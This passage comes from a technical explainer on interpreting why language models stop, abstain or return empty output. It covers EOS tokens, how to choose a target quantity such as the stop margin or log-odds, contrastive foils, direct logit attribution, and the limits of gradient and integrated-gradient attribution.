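# Explaining why language models stop, abstain or output nothing

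## What it means for a language model to stop, decline or output nothing

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour. Researchers studying language models usually start from a word the model wrote and trace which parts of the prompt and the network raised that word's score. Methods that need a written word to start from don't easily apply when the model stops, withholds an answer or outputs nothing. For example, a list may break off halfway, or a coding assistant may report back without having edited the file it had to fix. These cases matter because people rely on models both to finish what they start and to decline when they have no good answer.

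### How generation works and how it ends

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of some tens of thousands of items. Given the text so far, the network computes one score, the logit, for every item in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*, define it in a form equivalent to

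$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}},$$

where $z_k$ is the logit of token $k$ and the temperature $\tau$ is a setting that the user controls. A surrounding program picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. Under greedy decoding the program always takes the token with the highest logit. Under sampling it draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and as the temperature falls towards zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding.

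This loop does not end on its own. *A Non-monotonic Self-terminating Language Model* (2022) defines a non-terminating sequence as one in which the end-of-sequence (EOS) token never appears. The EOS token is a vocabulary item that carries no content, and it is a candidate for selection at every step, just as words are. Selecting it does not in itself stop the computation. In Forgather, a software toolkit for language models, the code halts generation by checking whether the newest token is the EOS token.

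Baptista and colleagues gave Qwen-2.5, a small open model, a puzzle about a man travelling between New York and Philadelphia and told it to answer only yes or no. The output was "Yes" followed by the EOS token, so the network ran twice and the program selected two tokens. Suppose that at the second step the EOS token had a logit of 5, a comma 3 and a full stop 1, with all other tokens far below. At temperature 1, softmax gives the EOS token a probability of about 87 percent, the comma 12 and the full stop 2. Greedy decoding ends the output there, while sampling continues about 13 percent of the time. With sampling, small chances of stopping add up over a long text. If the EOS token has a probability of 2 percent at each of fifty steps, the output ends within those steps with probability $1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 0.64$, although the EOS token was never the likely choice at any step.

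Models learn where to place the EOS token from their training data. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous number of documents, including what comes after each document's last token. In *Screening Is Enough* (2026), the correct prediction at that point is EOS, even though EOS never appears in the input. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) instead describes inserting EOS into the input at each document's true end and leaving the first token of the next document out of the training loss, so that the model is not trained to predict the opening of an unrelated text.

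A pretrained model has learned where documents end, but not necessarily where an answer should end. It may treat a request as a pattern to continue. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) gives the example of a request for a tiramisu recipe, which a model should not follow with a request for a cake recipe. Fine-tuning on example replies corrects this if the examples also teach the model where to stop. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced OpenAI's early work on training models to summarise, and appended an EOS token to every reference summary. They warn against the common shortcut of using the EOS token for padding as well. Training programs pad short examples to a standard length and ignore the padding when they compute the loss, so with this shortcut they also ignore the real endings, and the trained model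 often runs on without stopping. For the same reason, the set-up in *Supervised In-Context Fine-Tuning for Generative Sequence Labeling* (2025) keeps the loss on the EOS token.

Chat models typically end each reply with an end-of-turn token, as a sample dialogue in *Gemma* (2024) shows. Selecting this token ends the output, so it is a kind of EOS token. Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, also have an end-of-thinking token that marks where the working ends and the answer begins. The term "stop token" covers both end-of-turn and end-of-thinking tokens.

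*Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026) describes the standard arrangement, in which a language model predicts each token from the true preceding text during training but from its own earlier output in use. It therefore learns where other people's texts end, but in use it has to end its own text, which may already contain mistakes. *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025) cites earlier work on errors in both directions, with translation models stopping too soon and image-captioning models continuing after they had covered everything relevant.

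### Five outcomes that look like silence

A user often cannot tell why a reply is short or missing from the reply alone. The most familiar possibility is that the model selected a stop token. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, a page for developers using Claude, lists seven stop reasons that a response can include, and natural completion is the most common.

Several of the other reasons mean that the surrounding program stopped the model. The output may reach a length limit that the developer set, or fill the context window, which is the most text the model can handle at once. A developer can also choose a stop string, which is ordinary text that makes the program halt generation when it appears. In an example on OpenAI's help page, a model is prompted to write "Hello world" with "world" as the stop string. The program leaves the stop string out of the returned text, so the last word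 the user sees is "Hello", which did not cause the stop.

An output can be empty because the model ends its turn almost at once, or because it reaches its token limit before writing a visible answer. Anthropic describes the first case, in which replies of two or three tokens with no content end as natural completions. These typically follow the result of a tool, such as a calculator that the model has called. One cause is the format of the conversation. If the developer's program adds a line of user text after every tool result, the history shows the user speaking at that point each time, and the model ends its turn to fit the pattern. The user report *Empty response from chat call with small max_token set* describes what is apparently the second case, in OpenAI's open reasoning model gpt-oss-120b. With a limit below 1,000 tokens, a simple chat request returned no visible answer, although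 the model had used its whole allowance, presumably on its reasoning. The two cases look the same to the user, but in the second the model may never have produced a stop token.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a model that fills in text in blocks of 64 positions, starting with the position where it is most confident. The model sometimes produced an empty block by putting an EOS token in the last position, then in the one before it, and so on until the block held nothing else. In its training data, EOS tokens often sat at the ends of blocks and next to one another, so each of these predictions was safe. The developers fixed this by setting the EOS token's logit to minus infinity and using a separate end-of-turn token to mark the real ending.

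A model that abstains still produces text. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines abstention as declining to answer a query and sorts its wordings into five types: a statement that the model cannot help, a rebuttal of the question, several views with no preference among them, a cautious answer with a disclaimer, and an admission of insufficient knowledge or certainty. Abstention can also be partial, as when a reply declines to answer and then offers a guess. Wen and colleagues count replies that ignore or reframe the question as failures to follow instructions, not as abstentions. They give three grounds for abstaining: the question has no available answer, the model's confidence is too low, or the exchange conflicts with human values. A refusal, in the narrow sense, is an abstention because of harm. The scheme gives designers criteria for when a system should abstain,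 but it does not explain what inside a network produces the words "I don't know".

Finally, a model can write text without taking an action. An agent is a language model run in a loop by a program that carries out the model's tool calls, such as running a command or fetching a page. In Anthropic's sample program, the loop ends as soon as a response requests no tool. That response may contain several fluent paragraphs, but what needs explaining is why the model didn't call a tool.

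| Outcome | What ended the output | What there is to trace back from |
|---|---|---|
| Stop token selected | The stop token itself | The stop token's logit at the last step |
| Stop imposed by the program | A length limit, a full context window or a stop string | Ordinary words only; with a stop string, some that the user never sees |
| Empty output | A stop token at or near the first step, or a limit that ran out on hidden text | A stop token with little but the prompt before it, or hidden words |
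| Abstention | Usually a stop token after the words | Ordinary words, in many possible wordings |
| Action not taken | Usually a stop token at the end of the turn | A stop token, but none for the missing action |

### Why the stop token is a poor place to start

When a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", a researcher can infer from the word that the network connected a country with its capital, and can look for where that happened. The end-of-sequence (EOS) token gives no such clue, because the same token ends a finished answer, a list that breaks off halfway and a task that an agent has abandoned. The network also computes the token's logit with the same output weights in every case. The differences between the cases therefore lie in the internal state that those weights act on, and often also in the words that the model might have written instead.

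A model is asked to list the eight planets in order from the Sun. It writes "Mercury, Venus, Earth, Mars" and then the EOS token. The question "Why did it stop?" could mean at least three things here.

Someone who asks why a model stopped after "Mars" may want to know why it stopped then and not earlier. That question compares the step after "Mars" with the step after "Earth", and the answer might be that the four inner planets form a familiar group. Or they may want to know why the model stopped instead of going on to Jupiter. That question compares two tokens at a single step, the EOS token and a foil, which is the alternative the questioner has in mind. Strictly, the foil at this step is a comma, since "Jupiter" would have to come after one. Or they may want to know why the model stops at all, when a pretrained model might have gone on to generate another quiz question. Much of that answer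 lies in fine-tuning.

A model can stop because the logits of tokens that would continue the text fall, even if the EOS logit stays the same. Suppose the EOS token has a logit of 4 after both "Earth" and "Mars", while the comma's logit drops from 9 to 3. The output then ends after "Mars". A researcher who traced only the EOS logit would miss the drop in the comma's logit that made the model stop. So researchers need to choose the quantity to explain, usually some difference between logits, before they choose a method.

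### What the standard tools can establish

Most current language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. At each token position runs a vector called the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the update, leaving aside normalisation, as

$$x^{l+1} = x^{l} + \text{attention}(x^{l}) + \text{MLP}\big(x^{l} + \text{attention}(x^{l})\big).$$

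An attention head brings in information from other positions, and an MLP, or feed-forward sublayer, transforms the vector at one position. The outputs of these components add up, so a researcher can split the final logit of any token, including the EOS token, into a contribution from each component. The split shows which components raised the EOS logit, but not what caused them to do so.

A feature is a direction in the model's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an output) that tracks a recognisable concept. One such concept might be "this list is complete". *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) points to a large body of evidence that models represent concepts in this linear way. To find features, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates an activation vector by combining a few entries from a large dictionary.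 The dictionary is typically 16 to 128 times the size of the vector, according to Zhang and colleagues. The approximation loses some information, so a feature may miss part of what the activation carried. A feature's label is also a hypothesis until someone tests what the feature does.

Attribution scores each input token or internal part by its contribution to a chosen output quantity. The versions that take little compute use the gradient, the rate at which that quantity changes when the part changes very slightly, to estimate what a real intervention would do. Integrated gradients, a more elaborate version, adds up gradients along a path to the actual value from a baseline, a reference input or activation that represents absence. Its scores sum to the difference between the output at the actual value and at the baseline. Attribution is good for listing the parts of a large network that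 might be responsible for an output.

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read a property from activations. If a probe can predict from the state after "Mars" that the list is about to end, that state contains the information, but the network may not use it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from BERT, an older language model. A probe could read parts of speech from BERT's activations with over 97 percent accuracy, yet erasing the information that such probes rely on hardly affected the model's predictions.

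Finding out what a network uses requires intervening on it. Ablation removes or neutralises a part, for instance by setting its output to zero or to its average. If the planet list then continues to Neptune, the early stop depended on that part, at least under this way of removing it. Patching copies an internal state from one run into another, such as from a run that stopped after "Mars" into one that was about to continue. If the second run now stops too, the copied state was enough to cause the stop in that setting. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) describes this as the distinction between necessity and sufficiency. It also notes that its interventions changed the output of a probe, so they don't support any claim about which tokens the model would write. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) adds that patching results vary with the pair of prompts, the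 size of the patch and the measure of success. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that patching is also called causal mediation analysis and interchange intervention.

Steering adds a chosen direction to a model's activations to push its behaviour one way. Adding a direction can make a model decline harmless questions, but the model's ordinary abstentions may still have a different cause.

Joshi and colleagues use refusal to illustrate which claims each kind of evidence supports. If activations at a layer predict refusal, researchers can say that refusal is readable from that layer. If replacing those activations changes how often the model refuses, they can say that the intervention works under the tested conditions, but not that they have found *the* refusal mechanism. The claim that the model would have refused a prompt in a particular run if a certain activation had been different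 is a counterfactual. Joshi and colleagues hold that standard patching does not fully support such a claim, because it lacks a model of how the underlying variables would have responded. This restriction seems too strict for some purposes. Under greedy decoding, a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation replaced and see whether the output still ends. But the rerun does not show what the replaced activation represented, which people who ask why a model stopped usually also want to know.

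## Theory: which quantity to explain when the output is a stop

The obvious candidates for the quantity to explain are the EOS token's logit, its probability, the logarithm of that probability, the stop margin and the log-odds of stopping. The stop margin is the EOS logit minus the highest logit among all other tokens. Dräger (2026), in *Halting in Recurrent Sequence Models*, uses it to define the moment of stopping, since greedy decoding selects the EOS token once the margin is positive. The log-odds sets the EOS token against all the other tokens together:

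$$\ell = \log\frac{p}{1-p} = z_E - \log\sum_{j\neq E} e^{z_j}.$$

Here $p$ is the EOS token's probability, $z_E$ is its logit and $z_j$ is the logit of another token $j$. The last term, the log-sum-exp, combines the other logits into one score that is never lower than the highest of them.

### How the candidates respond to the logits

Suppose a vocabulary has only three tokens, and the logits are 5 for EOS, 1 for "and" and 0 for a comma. Softmax gives the EOS token a probability of about 0.976. Differentiating softmax, as Lerma and Lucas (2023) do in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, yields

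$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial z_E} = p(1-p), \qquad \frac{\partial p}{\partial z_j} = -p\,p_j,$$

where $p_j$ is the probability of token $j$. Dividing both by $p$ gives the gradient of the log-probability, which is $1-p$ for the EOS logit and $-p_j$ for the others. Dividing by $p(1-p)$ instead gives the gradient of the log-odds, which is 1 for the EOS logit and $-p_j/(1-p)$ for the others.

| Target | Value | Gradient for EOS | Gradient for "and" | Gradient for comma |
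|---|---|---|---|---|
| EOS logit | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.976 | 0.024 | −0.017 | −0.006 |
| Log-probability | −0.025 | 0.024 | −0.018 | −0.007 |
| Stop margin | 4 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Log-odds | 3.69 | 1 | −0.73 | −0.27 |

The raw logit can change without affecting the output, because softmax depends only on differences between logits. If some part of the network adds 3 to every logit, the scores become 8, 4 and 3, and the EOS probability is still 0.976. Attribution to the EOS logit would still credit that part with three units. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) prove in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that adding the same function of the input to every logit can change the logits' gradients arbitrarily without changing the probabilities. They conclude that individual logits are "meaningless on their own". *A Vulnerability of Attribution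 Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes an image classifier altered in this way so that its logits depend strongly on the units at one position of a late layer, while its output probabilities stay the same.

A part of the network can even raise the EOS logit and make stopping less likely. If it adds 1 to the EOS logit and 3 to the logit of "and", the EOS probability falls from 0.976 to 0.879. For a part with activation $x$, the chain rule gives

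$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x} = p\left(\frac{\partial z_E}{\partial x} - \sum_r p_r \frac{\partial z_r}{\partial x}\right),$$

where $r$ runs over the whole vocabulary. *ECSEL* (2026), which deals with a different type of classifier, derives the same form and draws the lesson that a feature raises a class's probability only when its effect on that class exceeds the probability-weighted average effect.

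Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probability, but the probability's gradient approaches zero when the model is nearly certain either way. The gradient includes the factor $p(1-p)$, which is at most 0.25 and is only 0.024 in the example. Larger changes to the logit also have little effect on the probability when the model is nearly certain. Adding 2 to the EOS logit raises the probability from 50 to 88 percent in an undecided case, but only from 97.6 to 99.7 percent in the example.

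When the EOS probability is already low, measuring the change in probability can hide the parts that keep a model writing. Suppose one attention head lowers the EOS probability from 0.001 to 0.0001 in the middle of a list. The probability falls by less than a thousandth, but the log-odds fall by 2.3. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) argues that measuring probability can miss negative components, meaning ones that push against the outcome. In its patching experiments on how GPT-2 XL recalls facts, the last token of the subject also looked more important when the effect was measured by probability than by the difference between two logits.

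Taking the logarithm of the probability keeps the gradient from vanishing only when stopping is unlikely. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to the EOS logit is $1-p$, which is near 1 when stopping is unlikely but approaches 0 when stopping is nearly certain, as is common at the end of a finished answer. A rise from 99 to 99.9999 percent adds only 0.01 to the log-probability, while the log-odds goes from 4.6 to 13.8. The gradient of the log-odds with respect to the EOS logit is always 1, and its gradients with respect to the other logits sum to −1, so adding the same constant to every logit leaves the log-odds unchanged. Using the log-odds does not fix flat regions inside the network.

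For a single input, the gradients of the probability, the log-probability and the log-odds differ only by a common factor, so they rank the parts of the network identically. The choice matters when researchers average over many stops, add up gradients along a path or make a large change. For instance, undecided cases dominate an average of probability gradients. Lerma and Lucas, who worked on image classifiers, generally prefer probabilities to logits, except for methods prone to vanishing gradients. They also tried log-probabilities and mostly saw little difference. In their illustrated example, the switch mattered only for a method that accumulates gradients over a series of inputs, as expected from the algebra.

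Some experiments support targets that include the competing outcomes. In *Why Not Other Classes?*, Wang and Wang (2022) proposed subtracting from a class's gradient the average gradient of the other classes, weighted by a softmax over those classes. The result is exactly the gradient of the log-odds. They compared it with "max contrast", which subtracts only the strongest competitor's gradient and so corresponds to the stop margin. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) repeated the comparison on nine networks in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, changing image pixels slightly along each gradient. Both contrastive gradients raised the probability and the accuracy, whereas the plain logit gradient and a version that subtracted all other classes with equal weight raised the logit. The equal-weight result is a reason for caution with language models, where an equal average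 over tens of thousands of tokens would consist almost entirely of words the model was never going to write.

The margin and the log-odds can have opposite signs, so that one indicates the model was inclined to stop and the other that it was not. If the EOS token has a logit of 5 and a thousand other tokens have a logit of 1 each, the margin is 4, so greedy decoding stops. But the log-odds is about −2.9, so sampling at temperature 1 continues the output 95 percent of the time. The margin is therefore the right quantity to explain when the output was decoded greedily. For a sampled output, the right quantity is the log-odds, computed from the logits divided by the temperature.

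### Choosing the foil

The stop margin uses the highest-logit token other than EOS as its foil. A researcher can also choose a different foil and explain the difference between its logit and the EOS logit. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) introduced this approach to language models. In its main example, GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". An attribution to "barking" alone usually gives most of the credit to the preceding word, "from", which explains the "-ing" ending but not the choice of verb. For the same prediction, the attribution highlights "dog" when the foil is "crying" and "stop" when the foil is "walking".

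Yin and Neubig tested the approach on sentence pairs in which a known word determines the correct grammatical form. For example, "teenagers" requires "themselves", not "herself". Contrastive attributions identified the known word better than ordinary ones, which did not always beat random scores. The benefit for human readers was smaller. Ten graduate students guessed which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. They were right 61.4 percent of the time with no explanation, 64.0 percent with an ordinary gradient explanation and 65.6 percent with its contrastive version. When GPT-2's choice was wrong, they were right only about 52 percent of the time with the contrastive version, barely above the 50 percent expected by chance.

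The method applies directly to stops. For the list of planets that breaks off after "Mars", if the foil is a comma, the question is why the list ended there. If the foil is a full stop, the question is why the model left out the punctuation, possibly because of the formatting of its training examples. Suppose one component adds 2 to the EOS logit, adds 2 to the full stop logit and subtracts 1 from the comma logit. Its contribution is 0 against the full stop and 3 against the comma, and both figures are correct.

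A foil should also be a token the model could plausibly have produced. Explaining EOS against "Jupiter" right after "Mars" would mostly credit parts that rule out a noun in that position. Yin and Neubig found that models use similar context to choose a target over linguistically similar foils. When the target was "he", for example, "she", "her" and "herself" fell into one cluster. So it may be reasonable to group the tokens that would continue a list, explain the stop against that group, and keep tokens that would start a new sentence in a separate group.

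### When the outcome can begin with many tokens

A chat model may have more than one token that ends its output, and an abstention can open in dozens of ways. The log-odds extends to a set $A$ of tokens:

$$\ell_A = \log\sum_{a\in A} e^{z_a} - \log\sum_{j\notin A} e^{z_j}.$$

The refusal score in *Steering to Say No* (2026) has this form, with tokens such as "Sorry" and "I" in the set.

Adding up token probabilities matters because one opening can be spread over several tokens. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that the ten tokens most strongly favoured by a probe's direction for abstention in Qwen3-1.7B were all encodings of the word "as". If ten such variants each have a logit of 2 and the first word of an answer has a logit of 3, comparing the strongest token on each side suggests that the model will answer. But the ten variants together hold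 79 percent of the probability shared among these eleven tokens.

Choosing which openings to include in the set is harder than summing over them. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) uses a single opening, "I can't", and sums over two forms of the apostrophe. About 88 percent of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's refusals in the evaluation data begin this way, yet a randomly chosen refusal scores higher than a randomly chosen non-refusal only about 76 percent of the time. A broader set can count ordinary answers as refusals, since many of them also begin with "I". In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) built their set by collecting the first tokens of replies that withheld an answer to unanswerable questions, pooling them across ten models and checking them by hand.

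*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) contrasts eight refusal tokens with eight compliance tokens, such as "Sure" and "Here", and then repeats the measurement on sixteen control pairs of token sets of the same size. Half of these pairs are random, and half also match the originals in the length of their output vectors. If a layer's contribution to refusal is no larger than its typical contribution to the control sets, the layer has a large output but no particular connection with refusal.

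Researchers can also score whole phrases, since a phrase's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) sums the probabilities of standard refusals and notes that the sum favours short phrases. As an alternative, it divides the best phrase's log-probability by the number of tokens. That makes languages easier to compare, but the result is no longer the log-probability of any event. If the list of refusals contains both "I'm sorry" and "I'm sorry, but", the sum counts twice every reply that begins with the longer phrase.

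### Splitting the margin among components

Like a single logit, a difference between two logits splits into contributions from individual components, because the final residual stream $x$ is a sum. Its terms are the input token's embedding, which is the vector the model starts from, and the components' outputs $c_k$. Before computing logits, the network normalises $x$, which chiefly means dividing it by a measure of its own size, $\sigma$. One can fold the remaining steps, such as rescaling each coordinate, into the output weights. If $u_t$ is the output vector of token $t$ and $f$ is the foil, then

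$$z_E - z_f = b + \sum_k \frac{(u_E - u_f)\cdot c_k}{\sigma},$$

where $b$ collects any constants and the embedding counts as one of the terms. Each term measures how far a component's output points in the EOS-minus-foil direction. This method is direct logit attribution. Suppose one head contributes 6 before normalisation, another −3 and an MLP 5, and $\sigma$ is 2. The terms are 3, −1.5 and 2.5, which add up to a margin of 4.

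The sum is exact for the run that took place. Reading a term as the amount the margin would lose without that component assumes that $\sigma$ stays fixed, but $\sigma$ depends on all the components. With $\sigma$ fixed, removing the first head in the example would leave a margin of 1. If its removal also shrinks $\sigma$ from 2 to 1, the margin is actually 2.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the error caused by holding $\sigma$ fixed. For each attention head in GPT-2 Small, they compared direct logit attribution with the effect of subtracting the head's output and renormalising. The average error was 49 percent of the average true effect. The error was zero in a version of the model that they had retrained to work without this kind of normalisation. They used the logit of the correct next word, so the 49 percent figure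 may not apply to a stop margin, where any error common to both tokens cancels.

The error from holding $\sigma$ fixed also depends on what the researcher wants to know. In models that only divide by $\sigma$ and add no constants afterwards, a change in $\sigma$ multiplies every logit by the same positive number, so the top-ranked token stays the same. Holding $\sigma$ fixed therefore gives the right answer about whether greedy decoding stops, but it can misstate the probability of a sampled stop. If $\sigma$ doubles in the three-token example, the logits become 2.5, 0.5 and 0, and the EOS probability drops from 98 to 82 percent.

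*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small and LLaMA2 7B that write mostly in directions that the output weights map to almost zero. These neurons change the model's confidence mainly through the normalisation, without changing the predicted token. Direct logit attribution would give such a neuron a score near zero, even if it affected the length of sampled outputs.

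Swapping a component's output and recomputing the normalisation avoids the assumption. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) did this in *Forbidden Facts* to explain why a model withheld a word. They told Llama-2-7b-chat to complete a factual statement without using a certain word, which was either the correct answer or an irrelevant word. They then copied components' outputs, one at a time, from runs that forbade the correct answer into runs that forbade an irrelevant word, and recorded the change in the log-odds of the correct answer. They chose log-odds partly because independent pieces of evidence add up on that scale. Copying the 35 most important of the 1,057 components together suppressed the answer as strongly as copying all of them. The components were varied, and the team could not fully work out how even one of the suppressing heads directed its attention.

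All these figures leave out a component's effects on later components. In *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), Heimersheim and Nanda discuss backup components, which become active when another component fails, and cite a case in which backups compensated for about 70 percent of the loss. Removing a head that directly contributes 3 to the margin might then reduce the margin by only about 1.

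Researchers can also use direct logit attribution to study why the model stopped at one step and not an earlier one. They compute each component's term after "Earth" and again after "Mars", keeping the comma as the foil, and subtract the first value from the second. In the planet example, where only the comma's logit changed, these differences would show which components account for the rise in the margin.

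### Length as a waiting time

With sampling, the length of an output depends on every step at which it could have ended. Baptista and colleagues write the probability of a text as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. Grouping all tokens other than EOS together as "continue" turns this into a formula for length. If $h_i$ is the stopping probability at step $i$, averaged over the outputs that get that far, then

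$$P(\text{stop at step } n) = h_n \prod_{i=1}^{n-1} (1-h_i).$$

Suppose the stopping probability is 1 percent at every step. About 37 percent of outputs then pass 100 tokens, since $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$. Half have ended by step 69, roughly a tenth end within 11 steps, and another tenth run past 229. The model has the same stopping probability in the short outputs as in the long ones. The network's computation explains why that probability was 1 percent, but only the random draw explains why a particular output stopped at step 37 and not at step 36. Under greedy decoding, such a model would never stop if some word were always more likely than EOS.

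Before tracing the cause of a sampled stop, it helps to check the stopping probability at the final step. If it was 97.6 percent after a fraction of a percent at earlier steps, the network's state explains the timing. If it was 1 percent, regenerating from the same point would usually produce more text, so the timing was largely due to chance in sampling, which a detailed account of the last step would not explain.

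Small influences can change the length of an output substantially when they act at every step. Raising a constant stopping probability from 1 to 2 percent cuts the share of outputs that pass 100 tokens from 37 to 13 percent. The log-odds rise by only about 0.7, from −4.6 to −3.9, which would look minor at any single step. Taking the logarithm of the formula and differentiating with respect to each step's log-odds gives a weight of $1-h_n$ for the final step and $-h_i$ for each earlier one. For an output that stops at step 100 in the 1 percent case, the final step has a weight of 0.99 and the 99 earlier steps have a combined weight of −0.99, so an analysis of the last step alone would miss half of what determined the length.

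Even under greedy decoding, which involves no randomness, the last step may not show what determined when the output stopped. Suppose the user asked for exactly four planets. After "Mars" the margin turns positive, and direct logit attribution finds the components that made it positive. But the word "four" in the prompt fixed the stopping point before the list began, and the network may have kept track of the count in a form that hardly affected the EOS logit until the end. Dräger argues that in recurrent networks, which carry a single state from step to step, that state can already determine when the output will end while the margin is still negative. He therefore treats stopping as a hitting-time problem, which asks how many steps remain until the state reaches the region where EOS has the highest logit. To find what determined the stopping point, a researcher has to change something earlier,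 such as the number in the prompt or the state that carries it, and see whether the stopping point moves.

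## Theory: why gradient attributions fail on absences

Even with a well-chosen target such as the stop margin, gradient methods can give a score of zero to whatever made a model stop, for two reasons. First, the outcome may be an absence. If a unit inside the network stayed off, the gradient through it is zero. Second, the cause may be an absence. If the output ended because a word or feature was missing, many methods score that word or feature as zero because they multiply its gradient by its activation, which is zero. The two problems need different remedies, and a single stop can involve both.

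### Units that stay off

A typical unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes the sum, called the pre-activation, through a function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, use the example $\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-2)$. With both inputs at 0, the pre-activation is −2 and the output is 0. A small change to either input leaves the output at 0, so both gradients are 0. Yet raising $x_1$ to 2.1 would turn the unit on, with an output of 0.1. The gradient correctly describes the effect of small changes, but someone who asks why the unit was off usually wants to know what would have turned it on.

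Many language models use smoother functions than ReLU, and for very negative inputs the gradient is tiny instead of zero. Softplus, $\log(1+e^z)$, has a slope of about 0.00005 at $z=-10$, although raising $z$ to 2 would increase the output from almost 0 to 2.1.

### Saturation

The gradient can also vanish when a unit is fully on. The function $1-e^{-5x}$ climbs steeply from 0 and then levels off. At $x=1$ its slope is only 0.034, but moving $x$ from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.993, about thirty times the change estimated from that slope. If $x$ measured the evidence that an answer is complete, the gradient would shrink as the evidence grew.

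The softmax that each attention head uses to divide its attention among positions saturates in the same way as the output softmax. Suppose a head scores one position at 10 and another at 0, which gives the first position 99.995 percent of its attention. If patching lowered the first score to 0, that share would fall to 50 percent, but the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.05 percentage points. *AtP* (2024) reports many such misses in gradient estimates of patching effects, especially for the queries and keys from which a head computes its scores. Its proposed correction recomputes the attention softmax exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network, which greatly reduced the number of misses.

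### What integrated gradients repairs

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) starts from a requirement called Sensitivity(a). If an input and a baseline differ in one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must receive a non-zero attribution. Plain gradients break this rule. The function $1-\text{ReLU}(1-x)$ rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and is flat after that, so its gradient at $x=2$ is 0 even though its output there differs from its output at the baseline $x=0$.

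Their method, integrated gradients, follows a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$. It averages the gradient along the line and multiplies the average by the distance each feature has moved:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

The attributions add up to $F(x)-F(x')$, a property called completeness, so the method always satisfies Sensitivity(a). In the example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so $x$ receives $2\times 0.5=1$, the whole change in the output. For $1-e^{-5x}$ with a baseline of 0, the attribution is 0.993.

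Integrated gradients can also reveal redundant causes that removing one input at a time would miss. For $1-e^{-5(x_1+x_2)}$ with both inputs at 1, removing either input alone lowers the output by less than 0.01, while removing both lowers it by almost 1. Integrated gradients from a zero baseline gives each input about 0.5. A finished list and a closing sentence might be redundant in this way if either would be enough to end an answer.

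How integrated gradients splits credit is partly a convention. When $x_1=1$, $x_2=3$ and the baseline is zero for both, it gives all the credit for $\min(x_1,x_2)$ to $x_1$. Shapley-Shubik, an older method from economics, gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between these results "somewhat subjective".

Computing the integral requires calculating the gradient repeatedly. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough, but they needed 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. *DeepLIFT*, a faster method, replaces the gradient at each nonlinear function with the function's average slope between baseline and input. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) found that DeepLIFT usually came close to integrated gradients, but not in recurrent networks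 that multiply activations. Transformers also multiply activations, in their attention heads and often in their MLPs, so DeepLIFT is a risky substitute for integrated gradients there.

None of this helps with the unit $\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-2)$ at $(0,0)$ if the baseline is also zero, because the input and baseline are the same point and every attribution is zero. Pramanik and colleagues show that a baseline of $(-1,-1)$ does no better, because the pre-activation is negative along the whole path. Completeness still holds, because the output is 0 at both ends and there is no difference to explain. With a baseline of $(2,2)$, where the unit's output is 2, each input receives −1, and together they account for the drop from 2 to 0. Integrated gradients can explain why a unit is off only if the unit is on somewhere along the path, and the attributions sum to a non-zero total only if the baseline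 gives a different output.

Pramanik and colleagues propose adding the second derivative, which measures curvature, and the effect of masking each token. Neither addition would help in their own flat example, because the second derivative of a ReLU below its threshold is also zero, and masking an input that is already zero changes nothing. Their method scored higher than integrated gradients on their benchmarks, but those benchmarks concern words that a model wrote.

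### When the cause is missing

Let $a$ be the activation of a feature that marks a list as unfinished, and suppose the stop margin is

$$f = b - w a,$$

with $b=3$ and $w=5$. If the feature is off, the margin is 3 and greedy decoding stops. If it were on at strength 1, the margin would be −2 and the list would continue. The output therefore ended because the feature was absent.

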